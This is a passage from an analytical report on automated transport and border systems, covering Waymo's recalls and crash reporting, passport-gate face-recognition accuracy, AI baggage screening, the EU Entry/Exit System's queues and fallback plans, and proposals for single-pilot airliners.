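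In May, Waymo restricted service while it worked on the problems, a step it had refused to take for Austin's schools. It paused taxis in parts of Georgia and Texas because of flooding, as CBS News reports, and took them off freeways. When NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) acknowledged the flood recall, the final remedy did not yet exist. Until a remedy is ready, limiting where or when the cars run is the sensible response because it removes most of the danger at once.

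Waymo issued its construction-zone remedy quickly, but it did not last. On 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA (2026) shows that the Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June, decided on a recall on 8 June, began updating cars on 16 June and began returning them to freeways on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that public freeway rides resumed in July. Just over four months after the cars began returning, three of them drove into the closure near Burlingame. The nine days between the first updates and the first returns were enough to install software on thousands of cars, but left very little time to learn how they handled real roadworks. Waymo could have sent cars with safety drivers past hundreds of construction sites before passengers returned.

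### What crash reports can find

Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles to NHTSA. This is the only national collection of reports on such crashes, and it can work well. For example, a company report led to the Santa Monica investigation, which opened five days after the collision.

The order is less useful for measuring safety, mainly because it does not require companies to report their mileage. IIHS also criticises its reporting thresholds. Until an amendment took effect in 2025, scraping a car's underside while entering a car park counted as a crash. The thresholds are now closer to those for human drivers, but companies still report crashes more completely than people do. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

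That criticism is right, and the remedy would take little work because the companies already record every mile. If they reported monthly mileage by city, software version and whether a person was on board, researchers could calculate crash rates for Tesla and Zoox as they now can for Waymo. Prompt reporting matters too. The Associated Press reports that NHTSA is also investigating why Tesla apparently failed to report crashes on time.

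Even perfect crash reports would not have revealed the school bus fault. Waymo says that its cars hit no one when the fault made them pass a stopped bus, so there was no crash to report. NHTSA learned of the problem from the media, and the school district's cameras then supplied much of the evidence. Most places have no cameras that would record a taxi driving through a flooded dip or around a fire crew. Companies should therefore also have to report a short list of serious violations that caused no crash, including passing a stopped school bus and entering a closed road. The list would need to be precise, or the companies that looked hardest for their own errors would seem the most dangerous.

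### One update for every car

When a conventional car has a dangerous fault, the manufacturer writes to the owners, and some never bring the car in. Waymo owned all 3,067 vehicles in the school bus recall and updated them within 12 days, so if the repair works, none of them still has the fault. Being able to update every car is also a large advantage over human drivers, because nobody can correct a bad habit in every driver in a city at once.

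But the school bus fault had also come from an update. The fleet drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known incident and the end of the repair. A human driver's bad habit affects one car, but this fault affected a whole fleet in several cities. Passengers had no way of knowing that the cars behaved differently in late September than in August.

Companies can limit the damage from a faulty update by giving it to a few cars first. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and an update causes a dangerous error once every 100,000 miles. If every car receives the update, there will be about 20 errors in the first week. If 5% of the cars receive it, there will be about one a week. Over four weeks, the company then has a 98% chance of at least one error that it could notice. For an error that occurs once in a million miles, that chance falls to 33%, so the company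 will probably release the update to the whole fleet, where the error will occur about twice a week.

A trial on a few cars therefore catches common faults but not rare ones, and it can miss seasonal ones entirely. A release tested in July, for example, will encounter hardly any school buses. Regulators could ask companies to show that they have tested each release against hazards identified in earlier recalls, with enough school buses, floods and roadworks to detect whether an old fault has returned. They could also ask companies to keep the previous version ready to reinstall. Reinstalling it is not always safe, because it may lack an unrelated repair. In the school bus case, however, Waymo knew by October that the error had appeared only with the August release. Reinstalling the earlier version, or stopping the service at school times, would have protected children while engineers finished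 the repair.

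## How accurate automated passport gates and baggage screening are

Passport gates are easier to test than driverless taxis. Testers can run millions of pairs of photographs through the software, knowing in advance which pairs show the same person, and count the mistakes. The error rates are now very low, but it is harder to use them to judge accuracy at a real border, where impostors are rare, choose their passports with care, and meet a human officer if the gate rejects them. Baggage screening also searches for something rare, and the public knows much less about how accurate it is.

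### From the passport chip to the open gate

The traveller places the passport on a reader, which scans the printed page and uses details from it to unlock a chip containing the passport holder's name, date of birth and photograph. The gate then checks a digital signature, which the issuing country created from the chip's contents with a secret key. If anyone has changed the photograph since then, the signature will not match. The gate also has to compare the traveller's face with the photograph, because a valid signature does not show that the traveller is the passport holder.

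*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how software compares a live picture with a stored one. The software finds the face in each picture, aligns the two faces, and uses a neural network to turn each into a list of numbers called a template. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar templates, so the software compares the templates and calculates a similarity score. It can also request another picture if the first is blurred, and check for signs that the face in front of the camera is not live.

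If the score reaches a threshold and the other checks raise no problem, the gate opens. Otherwise the traveller goes to an officer. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that it rejects. The border agency, not the software, should choose the threshold, because that choice sets the balance between these two errors.

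Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. The table uses invented error rates for an airport where 100,000 people a day use the gates and ten of them are impostors.

| Threshold | False non-match rate | False match rate | Genuine travellers sent to an officer | Impostors the gates admit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 1% | 500 a day | 1 every 10 days |
| Middle | 2% | 0.1% | 2,000 a day | 1 every 100 days |
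| High | 6% | 0.01% | 6,000 a day | 1 every 1,000 days |

To reduce both errors at once, the agency needs better software or better pictures.

### Two thousand referrals and ten impostors

At the middle threshold, the gates send about 2,010 people a day to officers. Around 2,000 of them are genuine, so an officer who approved everyone without looking would be right more than 99% of the time. Officers soon learn that the gates usually reject people for innocent reasons, such as a new beard or a nine-year-old photograph.

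People also miss more items in a search when those items are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. Impostors make up an even smaller share of the referrals in this example.

Officers find the comparison difficult even when impostors are common. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had Australian passport officers compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. If officers at the example airport made this error at the same rate, they would admit 1.4 impostors a day, while the gates would admit one every 100 days.

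The agency would therefore gain little by raising the threshold. The gates would admit fewer impostors, but they already admit hardly any, and officers would have three times as many referrals to check. Halving the false non-match rate without raising the false match rate would help more, because officers could spend twice as long on each referral.

Real officers have some advantages over those in the experiment, since they can question the traveller and examine the passport. The figure of ten impostors is also an assumption. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (2017) notes that nobody knows how many impostors reach the UK border, partly because of poor records of undocumented arrivals. If there were only one a day, officers would see about 2,000 genuine travellers for each impostor.

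### Officers compared with software

Experience does not seem to make passport officers better at matching faces. White and colleagues found that officers did no better than students at comparing photographs, and no better than the general population on a standard test. Some officers were very accurate, but not because they had served longer or had more training. An agency would probably do better to test its staff and give the referrals to the most accurate.

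Conditions at a border make the task harder. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) cites laboratory studies in which people erred up to 20% of the time, even with sharp, evenly lit photographs taken from similar angles. They became worse at detecting impostors over a long session and when they had to hurry.

Software can leave people with the hardest comparisons. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) studied the checks that officers make when somebody applies for a passport. Software searches a database and lists similar faces, and an officer decides whether any of them belongs to the applicant. In tests with real application photographs, people made mistakes on about half the lists. Passport officers who checked an average of 60 lists a day did no better than untrained students. The wrong faces were difficult to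 reject because the software had selected them for their resemblance to the applicant. A passport gate makes a simpler comparison, but it too leaves staff to check the faces it could not match.

Grother thinks software is far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when those people are tired, rushed, untrained or looking at faces from an unfamiliar population. He thinks people may do better with twins and siblings, or at ruling out a match by finding a small feature that appears in only one picture. Officers are therefore most useful when they do more than repeat the gate's comparison.

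### What NIST's tests show

NIST regularly tests face recognition software that developers submit, using photographs the developers have not seen. In its March 2026 update, an algorithm from Iris ID ranked 112th of more than 350 on photographs taken at borders, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. With the threshold set to allow one false match in a million, it wrongly rejected 1.08% of pairs of photographs of the same person. Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report* shows that the leading algorithms were already doing better in 2020, when they wrongly rejected 0.25% to 0.35% of such pairs in tests on visa photographs at the same false match rate.

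An airport benefits from this progress only if it updates its gates. In an example from Grother, algorithms from 2024 and 2025 strongly matched two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them. Cameras also matter, because the software works reliably only within a certain range of pose, lighting, expression and image quality. Grother calls this range the "capture envelope", and it resembles a taxi's operational design domain. A gate facing a sunny window may perform much worse than its software did in NIST's tests.

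If the gates at the example airport matched the Iris ID algorithm's error rates, they would refer about 1,080 genuine travellers a day and admit one impostor every 270 years. The second figure is not credible because it is calculated as if impostors were random strangers.

### Look-alikes and altered photographs

An impostor can choose a passport whose photograph looks like them. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* (2018) notes that modern passports are hard to alter, which makes borrowing or stealing a look-alike's passport more attractive. Suppose careful selection gave each impostor a 5% chance of passing the gate instead of 0.1%. With the same software and threshold, the gates in the original example would then admit one impostor every two days instead of every 100.

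Identical twins are the extreme case of people who look alike. Grother estimates that 0.7% of Americans have an identical twin. A gate that cannot tell twins apart poses little risk for most travellers, since few people have a twin willing to lend them a passport. But this weakness shows why an agency needs to test its gates on pairs of similar people as well as on random pairs.

Altered photographs create a different problem, because the picture that the gate compares with the traveller may already be false when the issuing country signs it. Software can blend two people's faces into one picture that resembles both. If a passport office accepts such a picture, the signature will be valid and either person may match the picture. Grother notes that countries create this risk when they let applicants supply their own photographs, and that it also affects countries that admit the passport holders.

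Passport offices find it hard to recognise a blended picture on its own, because detection software trained on one blending method often misses others. Border agencies have a better chance, since they can compare the suspect picture with a live picture of the traveller. The most reliable remedy is for passport offices to take the photographs themselves, but passports issued under the old rules will stay in use for years.

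### Differences by age, sex and origin

False match rates also differ widely between groups, which a single rate does not show. Grother reports results for men aged 20 to 35, using one algorithm at one threshold. The algorithm's developer, Innovatrics, is among those that Biometric Update lists as the most accurate.

| Both men born in | False matches |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
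| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

The software was about 15 times as likely to confuse two Ghanaian men as two Polish men. It confused a Polish man with a Ghanaian man at most about once in a million comparisons. An average over random pairs includes many of these easy comparisons, but an impostor would normally use the passport of someone of the same sex and a similar age and background.

The gaps can grow when age and sex also vary. According to a blog post by Verihubs, which sells identity checks, a 2022 NIST report found that a threshold that allowed one false match in 25,000 for Polish men aged 35 to 50 allowed about one in 35 for Nigerian women aged 65 and over. This compares extremes, and the gap varies between algorithms.

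False matches and false non-matches have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches happen mainly because two faces are anatomically similar, and they occur even in excellent photographs. Some groups may have more false matches because developers trained the software on too few faces from those groups. False non-matches depend much more on photo quality. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at the wrong height photographs very tall or short people from an awkward angle. An airport can fix its lighting and cameras itself but needs the developer to fix the software.

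Travellers from a group with a high false non-match rate are repeatedly delayed at gates and treated as suspects. A high false match rate instead makes a group's stolen passports easier for others to use. The agency could raise the threshold until the worst-affected group had an acceptable false match rate, but more genuine travellers would then have to see an officer.

Young travellers are also harder to match because their faces change quickly. Grother reports that one algorithm searched 1.6 million photographs for people first photographed ten years earlier, in their early teens, and missed 15.5% of the females and 22.3% of the males. A gate's task is easier because it compares the traveller with only one photograph, but a passport that a teenager keeps into adulthood is still likely to cause more referrals than one issued to a 40-year-old.

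False matches become more likely when an airport identifies passengers by searching the photographs of everyone it expects, instead of reading their passports. Suppose a camera system compares a stranger's face with photographs of 300 passengers. At the rates above, the chance of at least one false match would be about 1% if they were all young Polish men, and 18% if they were all young Ghanaian men. An operator would need a much stricter threshold for such a search, and would have to test the search directly because some algorithms do not compare the face with each photograph separately.

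### Finding weapons in baggage

A baggage scanner's detection rate is the share of bags containing a prohibited item that the software flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags that it flags. Suppose an airport scans 100,000 bags a day and ten of them contain a weapon. With a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the software flags nine of the bags with weapons and about 5,000 harmless bags, so about one alarm in 560 is real.

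Screeners therefore have the same difficulty with rare targets as passport officers do. Many airports insert fake weapons into the X-ray images to keep screeners alert and measure how many they find. Passport officers seldom get regular feedback about the impostors they miss.

Experiments suggest that software that detects explosives helps new baggage screeners more than experienced ones. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (2018), Hättenschwiler and colleagues tested staff from two international airports with and without the software. Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, and the software helped them only with detecting explosive material on its own. Staff with less than a year's experience improved at both. Detection was best when screeners could not dismiss the software's alarms, although false alarms rose slightly. This supports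 sending flagged bags straight to a search, but it does not justify letting the other bags through without a screener checking the images.

That depends on what people find in the bags the software clears. Suppose a screener working alone finds 80% of weapons, and a hand search finds every weapon in the bags the software flags.

| Arrangement | Images a person views each day | Weapons found out of ten |
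|---|---|---|
| Screener alone | 100,000 | 8.0 |
| Software, and a screener who finds 80% of the weapons it misses | 100,000 | 9.8 |
| Software, and a screener who relies on it and finds only 40% of those | 100,000 | 9.4 |
| Software, with a person viewing flagged bags only | About 5,000 | 9.0 |

If screeners stopped checking the bags that the software doesn't flag, this airport would be safer than before it bought the software, but less safe than if both checked every bag. A supplier could truthfully claim that the automated arrangement outperforms screeners working alone, even though an airport already using both would find fewer weapons after the change. The loss is smaller if the software misses weapons in the same cluttered bags that confuse people, because the screener then adds less. The software could also fail to recognise a new type of weapon in every lane at once, a common-cause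 failure that screeners with different experience might avoid.

European regulators have moved towards the last arrangement in the table. Hold baggage screening already works partly this way. According to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, explosives detection equipment can clear some bags without a person seeing the image. Cabin baggage screening has changed more gradually. When Frankfurt airport introduced software that detects prohibited items, staff still made the final decisions about what it found, according to Airport Industry-News' *Fraport Deploys AI Item Detection Systems at Frankfurt Airport*.

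The Netherlands approved Smiths Detection's software in October 2024, after tests by the Dutch research organisation TNO (Bielby, 2024, *Netherlands approves Smiths Detection’s automated detection algorithm*). In April 2026, the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) also certified the software for "alarm-only" screening, in which staff view only the bags that need attention (Bielby, 2026). The certificate allows an airport to work this way with one model of scanner, subject to its national regulator, but does not show how well the arrangement performs in daily use.

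ECAC (2026) lists approved software from two developers, SeeTrue and Smiths. SeeTrue's entry specifies the software version, scanners and trays. This precision is sensible because a new version might find more knives but miss more guns. But regulators keep the required detection and false alarm rates secret to avoid helping smugglers, so outsiders cannot judge whether the standard is high enough to replace a screener. Regulators could still publish whether lanes where people view only the images that trigger an alarm find more or fewer test weapons than lanes where people view every image.

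The certified software also searches only for a defined set of items. A screener may notice an odd item that isn't on the list, such as a laptop with an unusual battery. An airport whose screeners stop viewing unflagged images needs to know how often they notice such items, just as a taxi company needs to know what its drivers did besides driving.

### What the rules require of human review

EU border law requires a border guard to supervise automated gates, and refusing someone entry requires a reasoned decision by the responsible authority. A gate can therefore admit a traveller by itself but cannot refuse anyone entry. This protects genuine travellers from false non-matches but does little about false matches, because an officer has no particular reason to stop someone the gate has admitted.

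The EU's AI Act treats many uses of AI in biometrics and border control as high-risk, and requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. But it exempts biometric verification whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, which is what a passport gate does. The rules are stricter for systems that pick people out of a crowd remotely. Two competent people must generally confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this at borders if it would be disproportionate. The EU agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, according to Biometric Update.

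Baggage scanners come under aviation security law, and the Act requires EU officials to take its standards into account when they write new rules for such equipment. For now, how much humans review depends mainly on what regulators approve for each type of equipment.

The exemption for passport gates is defensible, since a wrongly rejected traveller can usually resolve the problem with an officer in minutes. But the border rules depend on the officer being a reliable safeguard, and White and colleagues' results provide little support for this. Bainbridge's warning about leaving people to monitor machines also applies. A better rule would require agencies to measure the gate and the officer together, by sending test impostors through without telling the staff on duty. By the zero-event formula, a checkpoint would have to stop about 60 test impostors in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that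 it misses fewer than one in 20.

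## What happens when automated border checks slow down or stop

An accurate border check can still strand travellers if it takes too long. In April 2026 the European Union finished replacing passport stamps with a database called the Entry/Exit System (EES), and people at some airports queued for hours at the busiest times. Even when the machines are working, an extra minute per traveller can overwhelm a hall that previously had enough capacity.

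### From passport stamps to fingerprints

The EES covers visitors from outside the EU who stay for up to 90 days in any 180-day period. According to the European Commission's *A more secure, efficient and convenient way of travelling for non-EU nationals* (2026), border staff register a visitor's passport details and biometric data at the first crossing, and later crossings need only a quick verification. The biometric data are a facial image and fingerprints. The EES also records each entry and exit, so software can count the days a visitor has stayed, which officers used to work out from passport stamps.

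Border authorities began registering a small share of these visitors on 12 October 2025 and had to register all of them from 31 March 2026. The system became fully operational on 10 April, and the authorities could no longer switch it off completely. The table shows the longest waits the industry reported during the rollout. The figures come from *Review of Schengen Entry-Exit System urgently needed to avoid systemic disruptions* (2025), by the airports' association ACI EUROPE, and from later statements, including IATA (2026) and A4E (2026), that it issued with two airline bodies.

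| Date | Share of visitors to be registered | Longest waits reported |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 10% | 3 hours |
| February 2026 | 35% | 2 hours |
| March 2026 | 50% | 2 hours |
| 10 April 2026 | All | 2 to 3 hours |
| July 2026 | All, but often without biometrics | 5 hours |

These are worst cases reported by organisations that wanted looser rules, so they do not show what a typical passenger experienced. The longest waits got shorter between December and February, even though the required share of registrations had more than tripled. Christmas traffic may explain part of the drop, but the number of registrations clearly wasn't the only cause of the queues.

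On the first day of full operation of the EU's Entry/Exit System (EES), one flight to the UK left without 51 passengers, according to A4E's *Entry Exit System disruptions on first day of full operations* (2026). Two days later, an easyJet flight left Milan's Linate airport for Manchester with 34 of its 156 passengers. Biometric Update's *EES rollout triggers delays, biometric suspensions at EU airports* reports that Lisbon, Porto and Faro stopped collecting biometrics on the morning of 11 April and resumed that afternoon. In December, Lisbon had already suspended the whole system for three months after waits that reportedly reached seven hours, according to Newswav's *EU’s Entry/Exit System rollout delayed until September*. *New biometric security scanners cause confusion, delays at European airports* (Denselow, 2026) reports that by August several European airports had gone back to having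 officers process arrivals.

### Seventy seconds or six minutes

The Commission said in April that registering a traveller takes 70 seconds on average "with the EES functioning at full capacity" (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission welcomes the fully operational Entry/Exit System*). ACI EUROPE called the figure unrealistic and estimated that registration actually took five times as long, or nearly six minutes (Jauns.lv, *Jaunā robežkontroles sistēma paralizējusi ES lidostu darbību*).

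The Commission's figure covers the registration itself when everything works, but not the queue, so it is compatible with a three-hour wait. A senior Croatian police official also gave 60 to 70 seconds, but said it depended on the skill of the person using the device. ACI EUROPE's estimate may include failed fingerprint scans, restarts and a second check by an officer, but Jauns.lv, which credits The Guardian, does not explain how ACI EUROPE reached it. IATA's figures are much closer to the Commission's. Sözcü's *Schengen’de yeni dönem yarın başlıyor* reports them as 20 to 25 seconds for a passport check before the EES and 90 seconds on average with it.

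ACI EUROPE's December statement allows a rough check on its later estimate. It said processing times had risen by up to 70% when airports had to register 10% of visitors. If the old check took 22.5 seconds, the middle of IATA's range, a 70% rise brings the average to about 38 seconds. If the other 90% of visitors still took 22.5 seconds, each registration must have taken about three minutes. At 70 seconds per registration, the average would have risen by only 21%. Three minutes is probably too high for a typical airport, because "up to 70%" describes the worst ones and outages may have caused some of the increase. Even that is only about half of ACI EUROPE's later estimate.

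The difference matters a great deal for a full aircraft. The next table shows how long it takes to process 156 passengers if they all need the same check and nobody else is in the queue.

| Time per passenger | Two desks | One desk or machine |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5 seconds (before the EES) | 29 minutes | 59 minutes |
| 70 seconds (Commission) | 1 hour 31 minutes | 3 hours 2 minutes |
| 90 seconds (IATA) | 1 hour 57 minutes | 3 hours 54 minutes |
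| 350 seconds (ACI EUROPE) | 7 hours 35 minutes | 15 hours 10 minutes |

Max Hume, who missed the flight from Linate after arriving nearly three hours early, said there were two officers and one working biometric machine, with about 16 others closed. If he was right, the shortage of machines is enough to explain what happened. By the Commission's figure, one machine would have needed just over three hours to register everyone on the flight, while 16 could have done it in under 12 minutes. The passport checks would then have been the slowest step, because even at 22.5 seconds per passport, the two officers would have needed half an hour.

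### Why a small delay becomes a long queue

At 70 seconds each, one desk can serve about 51 travellers an hour. If 46 arrive, it seems to have capacity to spare, but they don't arrive at even intervals. The desk stands idle during a gap and cannot save that time for the rush that follows. When arrivals and checking times both vary at random, a standard formula gives the average wait:

average wait = time per traveller × *u* / (1 − *u*)

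Here *u* is the share of the desk's capacity in use. Travellers wait an average of 70 seconds at 50%, nearly 5 minutes at 80%, about 10 minutes at 90% and about 22 minutes at 95%. Waits are shorter when several desks share one queue, but they still rise sharply as the desks approach capacity.

When arrivals exceed capacity, the queue grows until the rush ends. Suppose 600 visitors an hour arrive for three hours at a hall with ten desks. If each check takes 70 seconds, the desks serve 514 visitors an hour, and after three hours about 257 people are waiting, the last of whom will wait half an hour. If each check takes 90 seconds, the desks serve only 400 an hour, the queue reaches 600 people and the wait is an hour and a half, so a check less than a third longer triples the wait. If arrivals then drop to 300 an hour, the queue clears in a little over an hour with 70-second checks and in six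 hours with 90-second checks.

A Commission spokesperson told the Financial Times that long waits mostly resulted from flights arriving close together. The industry replied in ACI EUROPE's *Open Letter to President of The European Commission* (2026) that airlines publish their schedules a year in advance. In the example, the queue forms because the longer check coincides with a peak in arrivals. Either spreading the flights out or returning to the old 22.5-second check would remove it. Border authorities knew about the peak and the longer check before the launch and could have planned enough desks for them.

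### Which delays the automation caused

*‘Other factors could be at the origin of delays’* (Geraghty, 2026) quotes a July letter from Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner responsible for the system. Brunner wrote that where an airport has stopped collecting biometrics, processing should be about as quick as before, so remaining delays suggest too few staff or inadequate buildings. Airports usually suspend biometrics after a queue has formed, so some of the delay will outlast the suspension. But if ten desks returned to a 25-second check with 600 people waiting and another 600 arriving each hour, they would clear the backlog in about 43 minutes. If registering a passport without fingerprints is as quick as stamping it, long waits that persist for hours after that must have another cause. ACI EUROPE itself lists a shortage of border guards among the causes.

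Sözcü cites data from the Financial Times and Qsensor showing that the average July wait at Frankfurt doubled in a year, from 60 minutes to 120. The EES can explain at most the added hour. It is the most obvious possible cause, but passenger numbers and staffing may have changed too.

Some automated border kiosks cannot be used at all, which is a different problem from kiosks that work slowly. At the Port of Dover, where French police carry out the checks, £40 million of self-service kiosks were expected to stay closed all summer, according to The Connexion's *European airports at ‘critical point’ due to EES, warns trade body*. Buying more kiosks does not help if the software, the building or the staff are not ready for those already installed.

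The software also failed. ACI EUROPE complained of regular outages in December, and gates crashed at Gran Canaria's airport on 30 December and 10 January. Yet in May the Commission told airlines that the central system was stable, with no major issues, according to minutes from eu-LISA (2026), the EU agency that runs the system. The central system may have become more reliable by then. It can also keep working while a national connection or an airport's kiosks fail, so its availability figure alone would not show how often travellers could use the service.

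First-time enrolment should cause fewer delays as more visitors have records, but suspending biometrics postpones that improvement. If officers admit a tourist in July without taking fingerprints, the tourist has to enrol on a later trip, perhaps during another rush.

The Commission said in July that about 20 of roughly 1,500 crossing points were having difficulties, as EMN Belgium's *European Commission rejects calls to suspend the Entry/Exit System* reports. That is just over 1% of crossing points, but it is a poor measure of how many travellers were affected, because one large airport can handle more people than many small road crossings. Where queues grew even though the software worked, the fault lay mainly with authorities that introduced a longer check without enough officers and working machines. Brunner noted that they had had nearly a decade to prepare.

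### Holding travellers or checking them less

When a border check cannot keep up with passengers, staff can make everyone wait or let people through with less checking. Waiting preserves security at first, but like stopping a driverless taxi in traffic, it is not automatically safe, because a crowd creates new dangers. ACI EUROPE says passengers have queued outside terminals and on exposed aprons, where aircraft park. Crews have also had to keep passengers on board until the terminal had room for them, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Europa wciąż niegotowa na EES*.

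Staff may relax the check whether or not anyone planned for it. One passenger affected by the Gran Canaria failures said that when the machines failed a second time, staff stopped taking fingerprints and let people through.

According to the European Parliament's *Entry/Exit System*, EU law allowed countries to suspend biometric registration when waits became excessive, for 90 days after the full launch and then for another 60. Officers still had to register passports during these partial suspensions. In July, the industry requested a full suspension, which would have meant stamping passports again.

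The Commission refused because a full suspension could cause errors in calculating how long visitors may stay. If an officer stamps a visitor's passport on arrival and a machine records the departure, the database has a record of the departure but not the arrival. A partial suspension avoids this because the dates are still entered in the system, so it is usually the better choice when the database is working.

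The Commission's figures give a rough idea of how much a short partial suspension might reduce security. Brunner counted nearly 110 million entries and exits, 44,000 refusals (about one per 2,500 crossings) and 1,100 refusals of people identified as security risks (about one per 100,000). At those rates, if an airport stopped collecting biometrics for six hours while 3,600 visitors passed through, it could expect one or two of them to be people it would normally refuse, and a security case about once in every 28 such suspensions. Officers examining passports would still catch some of these people, since the reasons for refusal included expired documents.

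That estimate assumes that people who want to avoid the check do not know when it is off. An impostor who learns that an airport drops fingerprints every Saturday morning can travel then. Short, irregular suspensions are therefore safer than long or predictable ones. When the formal flexibility expired on 6 September, officials informally let nine countries delay full checks indefinitely, according to *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* (Liang, 2026). That arrangement is worrying for the same reason. Rzeczpospolita expects strict enforcement from January 2027.

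Airports could also relax checks on departing passengers first. Letting the wrong person leave is usually less serious than letting the wrong person enter, and the passengers stranded at Linate were leaving.

### What a backup plan has to state

CAPA's *ACI EUROPE and A4E call for 'immediate' EES operational changes* (2026) lists six changes that the two groups proposed in October 2026. They want to end double verification, improve biometric verification, prevent duplicate records, upgrade the app that lets travellers register in advance, and speed up automated gates for non-EU visitors. The sixth proposal would make partial suspension permanently available when waits become excessive. This is more modest than the full suspension they wanted in July, and it is reasonable as long as "excessive" is defined.

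Border checks will still need a fallback for some time, even as the technology improves. Only Sweden and Portugal use the existing app. EU negotiators have since provisionally agreed on a new one, but the law would allow four years to get it running, according to Biometric Update's *EU plans new digital travel app*.

The number of officers a fallback needs depends on whether the machines were doing officers' work. Returning to stamps makes each EES check shorter, so the hall in the earlier example, with 600 visitors an hour, would need five officers at 25 seconds per check, as four would fall slightly behind. Passport gates, however, do work that officers would otherwise do. Suppose ten gates take 20 seconds per traveller and together serve 1,800 an hour. If an officer takes 45 seconds, replacing the gates requires 23 officers, each with a desk. With only eight on duty, the queue would grow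 by 1,160 people in the first hour, and the last of them would wait nearly two hours.

These officers have to be trained before the failure. In January, Lisbon brought in soldiers trained as border guards, and Brunner offered countries staff from Frontex, the EU's border agency. Such reinforcements can ease a shortage that lasts months, but they cannot reach a hall in the first hour of an outage. Officers who rarely check passports by hand will also lose speed and skill, as Bainbridge warned about operators of automated plants.

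Working manually can also cause problems later for airlines. They had to check passport stamps until 6 October 2026, according to eu-LISA's minutes. They now query the system to see whether a visitor with a single- or double-entry visa has any entries left. If officers stamp passports during an outage and nobody records those crossings in it afterwards, the airline may get the wrong answer.

A plan for the 600-an-hour hall, which has ten desks and takes 90 seconds per visitor, might therefore look like this.

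| What the plan must state | Example |
|---|---|
| When to relax the check | 200 people are waiting, which means a half-hour wait |
| Who decides | The senior border officer on shift |
| What staff stop doing, and for whom | Taking biometrics, from departing passengers first |
| What happens if the whole system fails | Five trained officers with stamps open desks within 15 minutes |
| Where people wait | Indoors, with a limit on numbers and a way to hold back arriving flights |
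| How staff repair the records | They enter every stamped crossing within a day |
| When full checks resume | Fewer than 50 people are waiting and the system has passed a test |

The border officer has to decide whether to suspend biometric checks because airport operators do not control border checks. Suspending them when the queue reaches 200 people leaves time for the fallback to work. Staff at ten desks, taking 25 seconds per visitor, could then clear the queue in about 14 minutes, even with new passengers arriving.

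The airport can test most of its fallback plan by switching the automated checks off for an hour on a busy day and counting how many travellers the officers process. If the planned rate is 720 an hour and the officers process 500, the airport needs to add officers to the rota or reduce the maximum number of arrivals.

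## Going from two airline pilots to one

Anything that replaces an airline pilot during a flight must be ready at once, because an aircraft cannot wait the way travellers can when border machines fail and officers have to stamp passports by hand. Today that replacement is the other pilot. Removing one of the two therefore requires a substitute for this backup role and for everything else the second pilot does.

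### Three ways to fly with fewer pilots

According to EASA, EU rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet in commercial service and every other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Only small turboprops may fly with one pilot at night or on instruments.

The most modest proposal keeps two pilots on board. Both are at the controls for take-off and landing, but during the cruise one flies alone while the other sleeps. Regulators call this extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs). *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examined a version in which the resting pilot leaves the cockpit for up to 150 minutes. Pilots already take naps called controlled rest, but these last at most 45 minutes, and guidance gives the pilot another 20 minutes to wake up fully before taking control.

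A more radical proposal is to have only one pilot on board for the whole flight. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, reject simply flying today's airliners with one pilot, because regulators accept a lower level of safety for the small aircraft that one pilot may fly. Airlines could train a flight attendant or air marshal as a backup, but that person would have to be on every flight and keep in practice. Otherwise, automation would have to do the second pilot's work.

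In the remaining proposal, a pilot on the ground supports the one in the air. The ground pilot might work on one flight from start to finish, which would save no staff, or watch several flights and help whichever one needs it.

### The case for fewer pilots and the unions' reply

Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval to fly with one pilot during cruise, Travel Tomorrow reports. Airbus argued that crews could "better organise their presence in the cockpit". The main commercial motives are pilot shortages and cost pressure, according to the Swedish business site Realtid. Airlines now carry extra pilots on long flights so that they can take turns resting. If two pilots could do the work of three, an airline would need a third fewer pilots on those routes.

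That saving depends on regulators also extending the limits on pilots' working hours. Rutten and colleagues assumed they would not, and so expected no economic benefit. Airlines would still have to pay for new equipment and training. Pilots would get more chances to sleep, but the researchers could not determine whether crews would be better rested, because the pilot who stayed awake would have a harder job.

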